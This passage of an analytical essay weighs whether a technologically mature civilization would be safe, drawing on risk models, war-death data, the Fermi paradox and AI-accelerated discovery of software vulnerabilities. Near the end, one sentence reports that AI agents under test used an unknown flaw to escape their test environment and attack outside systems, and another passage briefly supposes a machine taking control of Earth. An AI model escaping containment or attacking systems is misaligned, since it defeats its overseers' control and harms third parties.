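The December 2025 version of the paper combines both kinds of risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be limited when rapid experimentation is especially dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this rate "may easily be high". Gan makes the same distinction for AI. During a pause in developing stronger models, those already in use would still add to the cumulative risk every month.

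### What happens at technological maturity

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their state-risk models that technology improves without limit, so they do not draw conclusions about a civilization whose technology has stopped improving. When these models are extended to such a civilization, transition risk ends, and its cumulative total is finite if the number of dangerous discoveries is finite and none of them makes catastrophe certain. The mathematics clearly supports this part of the optimistic view.

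Because state risk does not end, eventual catastrophe is certain in the model without policy unless the final hazard is exactly zero. Adding an ideal planner doesn't change this. Once technology has stopped improving, the planner faces the same choice and makes the same sacrifice every year, so the hazard stays constant. It stays above zero because removing it would require people to consume nothing. A more general result in the paper's appendix is that, under fairly mild conditions, the hazard does not fall to zero if consumption stops growing.

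In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. In the model, the hazard stayed constant, but the reader expected it to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The reader is right if most of the danger comes from new research. But if the hazard were 1 percent per century and four fifths of it came from existing dangers, such as stockpiles of nuclear weapons, stopping all research would reduce it only to 0.8 percent.

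A constant hazard might not matter much if wealth had made it low enough before technology stopped improving. With the numbers from the paper's simulation, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to A^(−0.2). Reducing it a millionfold from its peak, to roughly one in 600 million a year, would require technology to multiply potential consumption by 10³⁰. At 2 percent growth this would take about 3,500 years, and physical limits might well stop growth first. If β were 87 for sacrifices of every size, multiplying potential consumption by between 1 trillion and 2 trillion would be enough. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that a limit on technology can also limit how far wealth can reduce the hazard.

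Technological progress that slows but never stops may also be too little for lasting survival. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power must be greater than 5 for there to be any chance of surviving forever, given the simulation's values of α, β and γ. Under the growth equation that Bloom and colleagues fitted to the US economy, technology would eventually grow roughly as the 0.3 power of time if the number of researchers stayed constant. People would keep getting richer for as long as they survived, but the hazard would fall too slowly for them to have any chance of surviving forever.

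All this assumes that the hazard at maturity is known. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a mature civilization is completely safe from itself, and a 90 percent chance that its hazard is one in ten thousand a year. Its chance of surviving a million years is then 10 percent, and so is its chance of surviving forever, because in the less favorable case it would almost certainly not last a million years. Being unsure whether maturity is safe is therefore not a reason to conclude that a mature civilization is doomed. But the chance of very long survival can be no higher than the chance that the hazard is extremely low or keeps falling.

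The hazard could keep falling for reasons the models leave out. After the last invention, people could spend centuries building defenses they already knew how to make and dismantling old weapons. The hazard would fall for a while, then level off again once every useful defense was in place. Institutions might also continue to improve after machines had stopped improving.

Risk can also fall without new inventions if a civilization makes more copies of whatever needs to survive. Suppose each of its settlements independently has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed in any century, and the survivors rebuild the lost ones before the next century begins. With n settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is (1/2)ⁿ. Eubanks calculates that a civilization that starts with one settlement and adds another every century has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever.

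Much slower expansion would also be enough. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time. In the example, adding one settlement each time the civilization's age doubles makes the hazard fall as 1/t, which is just too slow for lasting survival. Adding two makes it fall as 1/t², which is fast enough, and the civilization would need only about 200 settlements after 10³⁰ centuries.

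This works only if no single danger threatens all the settlements. As Eubanks points out, any constant risk of losing all of them together, however small, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. Settlements on different planets would face largely independent risks from asteroids and volcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that risks from people would be nearly as independent. A group able to release a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth might also be able to send it to Mars, and a few colonists would probably not stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth. He allows that settlements many light-years apart might have years of warning, but civilization would need many millennia to spread that far.

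## What history and the absence of visible civilizations show

Nobody has observed a technologically mature civilization, so evidence about how safe one would be must be indirect. Historians can count dangerous inventions and deaths in war, and astronomers can look for civilizations elsewhere. All this evidence comes from a world that has survived so far, which limits what anyone can learn from it.

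### Destructive inventions since 1900

If dangerous discoveries were running out, they should be becoming less frequent. The table lists methods developed since 1900 that could plausibly let a single attack kill at least 100,000 people. Somebody has demonstrated each method, even if only on animals, and each was either new or at least 100 times as powerful as earlier weapons of its kind.

| Year | Development |
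|---|---|
| 1936 | A German chemist looking for insecticides makes tabun, the first nerve agent |
| 1942 | British scientists test anthrax bombs on sheep |
| 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bombs |
| 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb |
| 2001 | Australian researchers engineer a mousepox virus that kills even vaccinated mice |
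| 2012 | Two laboratories make viruses derived from bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets |

These criteria exclude the chlorine gas of 1915, because all the gas attacks of the First World War together killed about 90,000 people. They exclude long-range missiles because these deliver bombs that already existed. They also exclude the March 1945 air raid on Tokyo, which killed around 100,000 people, because it used ordinary fire bombs on an enormous scale. AI is left out because people disagree about whether it meets the criteria.

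Four of the six developments came before 1963, the middle of the period, and almost fifty years passed between the hydrogen bomb and the mousepox experiment. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because six is a very small number. If each development had been equally likely to fall in either half of the period, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of at least four falling in the first half. The list also leaves out anything that governments have kept secret.

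A simple count of these discoveries doesn't show the change in who makes them. Turning nerve agents, anthrax and nuclear physics into weapons took large government programs. Small research groups did the two virus experiments, as Sotos (2017) points out in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Dangerous discoveries could become rarer while the number of people able to use them keeps growing.

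### Six centuries of war deaths

Whether defenses keep up with weapons is a separate question, and war deaths are one way to study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) charts war deaths per capita worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year, but Tabarrok sees almost no long-run trend. Wars killed about the same share of people in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. No later technology moved the death rate far outside the range it had covered by 1650.

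Tabarrok finds a similarly stable balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, but hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. That is faster than the economy grew, but he considers it about what one would expect as more of the economy moved online. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. He infers that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

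The share of humanity killed in conflict each year shows some sign of a long-term decline. A reader of *The puzzle of war* fitted a line to the logarithm of that share from 1400 to 2000. The fitted share fell by nearly half per century, or almost fiftyfold overall, although the date explained only about 8 percent of the variation. On a logarithmic scale, a very quiet year can affect the line as much as a very bloody one, so typical years may have become much more peaceful without the worst years becoming any milder.

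The worst years matter most for the survival of civilization, and a chart of past deaths is a poor guide to them. Suppose that from 1945 onward there was a 1 percent chance every year of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected toll would be 0.5 percent of the population a year, roughly the rate at which people died in the Second World War. But there would be an even chance of reaching 2013 without such a war, in which case the chart would look exactly as it does.

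The writer Gwern, replying to Tabarrok, gives examples of weapons that will never appear in such data. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb so large that its owner could set it off at home, and others have proposed "salted" bombs that would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. Gwern knows of no serious scientific doubt that such weapons would work. Nobody has built them because a government that wants to survive has no use for them. Fewer than ten governments have ever been able to build them, so their restraint is weak evidence of what thousands of individuals would do.

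Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the stability exists because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the territory they conquer, and hackers need secure computers, so a technology that makes attack or defense easier may not favor either side. This is plausible for states and criminal gangs, but another reader, Wei Dai, objected that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. David Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis, added that if the explanation is right, it is a reason to worry more about biological weapons, because the condition that kept the past stable would not hold for them.

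### Whether technology favors attackers in war

Deaths may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply from February 2024, suggests measuring changes in territory instead, because wars can be longer and deadlier when defenders have the advantage. In the First World War, for example, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches made attacking extremely difficult, and millions of soldiers died trying. The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a similar result. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do fairly little damage. Wars are most destructive when the advantage is moderate. War deaths could therefore stay flat even if the offense-defense balance changed a lot.

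Political scientists have argued about these changes for decades, mostly because of a theory about what causes wars. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) traces the theory to an influential article by Robert Jervis, who held that states compete more fiercely when attacking takes fewer resources and becomes more effective. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) also argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

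Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, is more skeptical. He examined four major changes since 1850: railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology can occasionally favor attackers or defenders, but that people's beliefs about the balance have little effect on how likely they are to go to war. His disagreement is mainly about the causes of war.

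The idea of a balance between offense and defense is useful even to people who think all states want more power. A government that wants to conquer its neighbor still has to judge whether an attack would succeed, which depends on weapons and geography. A wide sea protects a country from invasion, whereas fast armored attacks, or missiles accurate enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, make striking first more tempting.

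Measuring the balance is much harder. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed using the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender spends protecting it. But that ratio depends on geography, on how skillfully each side fights and, according to the models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, on how much both sides invest. France had tanks roughly as good as Germany's in 1940 and still lost within six weeks, so the result of a war is a poor guide to the balance of technology.

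The advantage in war has nevertheless sometimes swung sharply between attackers and defenders. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) writes that castles favored defenders for much of the Middle Ages, until states developed cannon and the institutions to pay for them. Rifles and field fortifications favored defenders again from late in the American Civil War until near the end of the First World War. Tanks and aircraft then helped attackers. Hammes expects cheap drones and constant surveillance from space to help defenders once more, because moving armies are easy to find. He insists that technology alone never caused these shifts.

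This history is only partly reassuring about technological maturity. Each time one side gained an advantage, people later found ways to reverse it, often using new inventions. A mature civilization would have few inventions left to make, so the last shift in advantage could be permanent, and we can't tell from the record which side would benefit. Hammes also limits his argument to wars between major powers and notes that conflicts with other groups follow different patterns, so even a clear trend in his favor would be little evidence about "easy nukes".

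### What survival so far can show

People who study their own civilization's past will always find that nothing has wiped it out, however dangerous that past was, because a civilization that had drawn a sufficiently deadly black ball would have no one left to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record misleadingly comforting.

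Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity would have only a 10 percent chance of surviving it. If such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a million years, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 9 percent, would therefore have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the disaster gets deadlier, and for events certain to cause extinction, they conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates drawn from history.

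Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate implies, but points out that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that the rate is low. In his analysis the two effects cancel out, and over a long enough history the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true rate.

Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them live to 100, that is very good evidence. To show that humanity's position can be informative in the same way, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence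 that the Earth is fairly safe. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history, so it is hard to see why he should draw a different conclusion. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple estimate, though its author is extremely uncertain.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that the risk of extinction from existing technology since 1945 has been either zero or 1 percent a year, and that both seemed equally likely at the start. A safe world was certain to last 80 years, and the dangerous one had a 45 percent chance. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the world is dangerous is now

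0.45 / (1 + 0.45) = 31 percent

If Thomas is right, 80 years of survival have reduced the probability from 50 to 31 percent. Someone who thought survival was no evidence would leave it at 50 percent. Survival is much stronger evidence against very high risks. If the alternative were a risk of 10 percent a year, its probability would now be about one in 5,000.

Humanity has survived natural dangers for 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be only about one in a million. The record for technology is much shorter and covers only inventions that people have already made. If every development as important as the six since 1900 had a 10 percent chance of being fatal, humanity would still have a 53 percent chance of surviving six of them. Surviving all six rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 39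 percent per development.

Survivorship bias is less of a problem for the disasters in the vulnerable world hypothesis, because most of them would leave witnesses. For example, billions of people would survive a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity. The absence of such a disaster since 1900 is therefore ordinary evidence that existing technologies have not made one extremely likely, whichever side is right about extinction.

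### Why the sky looks empty

Other civilizations could provide the record that humanity lacks. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where all the extraterrestrials were. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and most estimates of the time needed to settle it are around ten million years, a small fraction of its age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. A survey of 100,000 other galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

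Robin Hanson suggested that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely improbable, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that the filter could lie in humanity's past, for example at the origin of life, or in its future, if technological civilizations usually destroy themselves. A black ball that nearly every civilization draws would be a future filter.

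An empty sky should worry people less if they already thought life was likely to be rare. Suppose that, before considering the empty sky, they see a 10 percent chance that some discoverable technology destroys practically every civilization. In this example, the sky will look empty if such a technology exists or if life is rare, and will otherwise be full of visible civilizations.

| Initial probability that life is rare | Probability of a universal destroyer after seeing an empty sky |
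|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

The absence of visible civilizations should alarm someone who was sure that life is common, but someone who already expected life to be rare learns almost nothing about the future from it.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that scientists know too little to be confident that life is common. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long civilizations remain detectable. They often use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the guesses are.

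A simplified example in the paper multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilization. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor can instead vary over its full range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors may happen to be very small.

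The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins, for which Sandberg and colleagues consider a range of 200 orders of magnitude conservative. Using their own estimates for every factor, they find a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. When they also account for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, the chances rise to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The lower figures are based only on the failure of radio searches of nearby stars to find anything, and the higher ones on the assumption that nobody has ever settled this part of the galaxy.

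An empty sky should change the most uncertain estimates most. In the calculation, the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime falls by about half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. They add that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the empty sky. If 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 percent could still fill the galaxy.

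This conclusion would no longer hold if discoveries in biology narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars, for instance, would make a difficult origin of life a much less likely explanation. Finding the remains of complex animals there would be worse news, because it would show that several later steps were fairly easy too.

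Two papers from 2026 show how much depends on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about 5 billion years, and that every one of them eventually produces a technological civilization. If each civilization lasts L years, the number in existence at any time is

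10⁶ × L / (5 × 10⁹) = L / 5,000

Civilizations must last 5,000 years or less on average for there to be no more than one civilization. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions about life, not a prediction. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the limit would rise to 5 million years. They also find that civilizations lasting up to about 100,000 years could exist at the same time without finding one another.

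Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, doubt that the lack of alien signals is surprising. People have been able to listen for radio signals for only about 65 years, and probably can't detect a civilization more than a few hundred light-years away. In simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of having received a signal by now was less than 42 percent. It was less than 6 percent if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age, as it did on Earth. Their argument explains the lack of signals better than the lack of settlers, who would have had billions of years to arrive.

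### Biotechnology as a universal destroyer

Sotos, a physician, takes the possibility of a universal destroyer more seriously and proposes biotechnology as one. He expects any intelligent species to develop biotechnology to cure its diseases, but the same knowledge can be used to cause them. He also expects this to happen while the species still lives on a single planet.

His model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilization is still there after y years is

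(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology it could be far higher. More than 1.5 million people were authors of scientific papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and almost 180,000 of them contributed to at least five.

If a million people in a civilization are able to destroy it, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in a given year, the median civilization lasts about 700 years. Half of the remaining civilizations are lost every 700 years, so after 56,000 years only about one in 10²⁴ is left. This would explain why we see no other civilizations, even if each of the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the visible universe had once had one.

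Sotos argues that a civilization could remain defenseless for 56,000 years because it could face a long series of different attacks. If a million attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, the civilization is exposed for a million years. Influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ from the original in just two letters of its genetic code, though only a tiny proportion of them would behave differently. On this account, the danger would end once defenders could counter every attack, but hardly any civilization would survive that long. Broad defenses such as air filters would greatly reduce the number of attacks that had to be countered one by one.

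The more serious weakness is that the model gives every civilization the same E and P forever. Sotos notes that differences among the people within a civilization make its prospects worse, because one person determined to destroy it is enough. But differences between civilizations increase the number that survive. If just one civilization in a thousand found a way to reduce its risk almost to zero, about one in a thousand would still exist after 56,000 years, instead of one in 10²⁴. The model can therefore explain why we see no other civilizations only if practically all of them fail to solve the problem.

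### Mature civilizations and the empty sky

If many civilizations in this galaxy had reached maturity and sent out self-replicating probes, as Bostrom expects mature civilizations to do, people would probably have noticed. The absence of any sighting is evidence that life is rare, that civilizations seldom reach maturity, or that mature civilizations don't expand visibly, but it doesn't show which.

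A civilization could also be mature, safe and invisible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that the rare step may be building industry that can expand beyond the home planet without constant supervision. Civilizations that never took this step might survive at home for a very long time, and from a distance they would look the same as civilizations that had destroyed themselves.

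Even if some technology destroyed every civilization, that would not show whether technological maturity is dangerous. To explain an empty sky, the technology would have to destroy civilizations while they are still young and confined to a small region, as humanity is now. A mature civilization with a one in ten million chance of being destroyed each year would almost certainly be gone within a billion years, but it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the ten million years it might need to settle the galaxy. Its settlements, or their ruins, could then be visible for a very long time.

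## Whether software vulnerabilities run out

Software is a useful test case because programmers have searched thousands of programs for dangerous flaws, some of them for decades, and we can't observe many civilizations searching for dangerous inventions. A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files or take control of the machine. A program that nobody changes is a finite text with a finite number of mistakes, so if searching can ever use up a supply of dangers, it should be able to do so in such a program.

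### Why more searching can help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both increase their efforts in proportion. Their first model is an invasion in which the defender can't tell where along the border the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates as many troops as will fit in a few places, but it needs to outnumber the defenders there because advancing is harder than holding a position.

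Suppose the border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and each unit of defenders stops two units of attackers. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit of defenders. They stop 0.2 units, and 0.8 break through.

| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
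|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can push more troops through a thin line, but the defender benefits later, once the line has no thin places left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in software.

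An attacker gains most from a flaw that the developers don't know about. Security researchers call it a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, both at random, the attacker will have on average

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. The fraction (N − D)/N is the share of flaws that the defender missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the other side.

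| Chance of finding each flaw | Expected number known only to the attacker | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and then they help the defender. But a single flaw may be enough to break in, and defenders who find 99 percent of the flaws will still probably leave the attacker at least one. Larger systems are harder to protect because they have more flaws. In a system with 10,000, defenders who found 99.9 percent would still leave the attacker about ten.

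The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that each discovery takes the same effort as the last, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The third assumption is probably too pessimistic. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and each side finds 90 percent of them, while the other 50 are hard and each side finds 10 percent. Each side still finds half of all the flaws, but the attacker can now expect 9 zero-days instead of 25, because the two sides mostly find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than human researchers do.

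More effort on both sides ends up helping the defender only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point stops attacks there. Missile defense may not meet the first condition. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, 1 percent of the missiles get through. That is one missile out of 100, but 100 out of 10,000, so the target suffers more as both arsenals grow. Defenders could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible without the interceptors hitting one another.

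### Sparse or dense

The security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing a flaw makes a program noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but it is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense, since attackers have plenty of others to use.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, prove that there is no limit to the number of software flaws. They wrote a program that starts with eleven flaws and writes another module containing five more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, each of which would qualify for its own entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. The proof settles little, because nobody doubted that people could keep writing bad code forever. Geer's question is about programs that people already use, and each version of such a program has a finite number of flaws, though possibly a very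 large one.

Early measurements were mixed. In 2004 Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that searching was depleting the flaws in mature software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos describe the discovery rates he measured for two widely used web servers as roughly constant. Such rates are consistent with a dense supply of flaws, but also with a shrinking supply and a growing number of people searching.

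Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. They followed it for seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and separated flaws present at the start from those introduced by later code. Reports of the original flaws became significantly less frequent, but slowly. The median original flaw lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began. If half of the remaining flaws had disappeared every 2.6 years, about 14 percent would have been left at the end. The original flaws still accounted for 62 percent of those reported. These figures all exclude flaws that nobody had found.

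### Counting what nobody has found

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has proposed a way to estimate the flaws a search has missed, adapted from how ecologists estimate the number of species in a forest. It applies to fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program enormous numbers of altered inputs and records the crashes. The method treats each flaw as a species and each crash as a sighting. If most crashes come from flaws already seen, the search is probably nearly complete. If many flaws have turned up only once, there are probably others still to be found.

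A formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for codebreaking makes this exact. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is approximately

f₁ / n

where n is the number of sightings so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has recorded 1,000 crashes from 200 different flaws, 50 of which caused only one crash each. The chance that the next crash reveals a new flaw is about 50/1,000, or 5 percent. A related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), gives a rough minimum for the number of flaws still missing, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 25, at least 50 or so flaws remain.

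A search for software flaws can become too expensive long before it finds every flaw. In experiments on almost 300 programs, Böhme and Brandon Falk found in 2020 that doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but finding one more flaw in the original time may require twice as many machines. At that rate, ten more flaws would require about a thousand times as many machines.

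The estimates also cover only the flaws that a particular method can find. A fuzzer that has found nothing new for a year may have found all the flaws it can trigger, while a different kind of search could still find many more.

### AI searches of old code

In early 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox and found more than 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Within weeks a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more security flaws. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of those were "high severity" and that Mozilla fixed 423 flaws that April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. At least twelve times as many security flaws therefore remained after the first search as it had found.

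Mozilla nevertheless thinks the end of undiscovered vulnerabilities is approaching. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that attackers have relied on flaws that people could find but machines couldn't, because an attacker needs only one and can spend months looking for it. If machines can find everything that people can, discovery becomes easy for everyone and attackers lose that advantage. Holley calls the defects "finite", and Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found all those discovered so far, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports. This is encouraging if the best human researchers were already close to the limit of what can be found. If they weren't, later models will find flaws that no person would have noticed, and Mozilla will have to search again.

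In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. In the example with 100 flaws, if defenders find 90 percent and attackers find 10 percent, the attackers are left with only one zero-day on average. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, shows how short the defenders' lead can be. Four months after partners received Mythos Preview, a Chinese company released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 turned flaws into complete working attacks in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

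The Firefox figures may overstate how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Part of the increase may come from how Mozilla searched rather than from the model itself. Security Boulevard describes an automated search system built around the model, and Mozilla also credits other AI models in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

AI systems have also used new flaws outside any planned search. Lbath and colleagues mention that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. They then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had evidently found at least one flaw that people had missed, though a single incident can't show how many remain.

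The evidence from curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations, is harder to interpret. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recalls in *The pressure* (2026) that Mythos Preview's first scan found only one minor flaw. He credits decades of careful work, but adds that curl still has security problems. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. One of the 22 it fixed in October was serious enough for the developers to bring the release forward, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

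In November another Anthropic scan reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed most of the others as ordinary bugs, many of which no user had run into. Stenberg calls the severity of the findings trivial in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Serious flaws in curl may be becoming scarce, but the developers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and the scan came only weeks after the serious flaw in October.

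### Whether the supply is shrinking

Across all software, discoveries are still rising fast. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, used to fix about 500 such flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release now fixes nearly 2,000.

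A surge like this could mean that there are far more flaws than anyone thought, or that people are clearing a backlog. A simple model helps to distinguish the two. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a June 2026 paper, treats hidden flaws as a pool that shrinks as people find flaws and grows as they write new code. Suppose a large collection of software has 10,000 hidden flaws, people add 1,000 a year, and searchers find 10 percent of the pool a year. Searchers then find 1,000 flaws a year, as many as people add, so the pool stays at 10,000.

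Now suppose AI makes searching ten times as fast. Discoveries jump from 1,000 a year to 10,000. As fewer hidden flaws remain, discoveries fall to about 4,300 a year after one year and about 1,450 after three, and eventually return to 1,000. At that point people are finding as many flaws as before, but only 1,000 remain hidden instead of 10,000. Software can therefore become much safer while people keep finding flaws at the same rate, and discoveries can stop only if people stop adding flaws.

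The age of the flaws found is a better guide. In this example, the average flaw goes undiscovered for ten years with the old tools and one year with the new ones. Stenberg proposes the same test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If tools could find nearly everything, developers should soon be fixing only recent mistakes. The average age of newly found vulnerabilities in curl had not begun to fall by April 2026, and he concluded, "We are not close". But that was early, because even in the favorable model, the first flaws found after searching improves are as old as the rest of the pool.

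The wider data, which run to October, support the same conclusion. Among flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could determine, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, and old flaws' share of the total had grown. If AI had only made the existing kind of search faster, that share should have stayed level or fallen. The increase suggests that the new tools are finding flaws the older ones could not, and so that the number of findable flaws has grown. The evidence is best for the Linux kernel, since the age is known for only 2 or 3 percent of other flaws.

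Duplicate bug reports give the optimists some support. Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau, in a comment quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), wrote that duplicate reports from different people now arrive every day, which had "never happened before". An older estimate was that outsiders rediscovered only about 5.7 percent of secretly held zero-days each year, so a spy agency could expect half of its collection to stay secret for twelve years. If different people often find the same flaws, fixing one is more likely to take it away from an attacker. But duplicates may show only that people are searching with the same tools, like the people using the same net in the fishing example.

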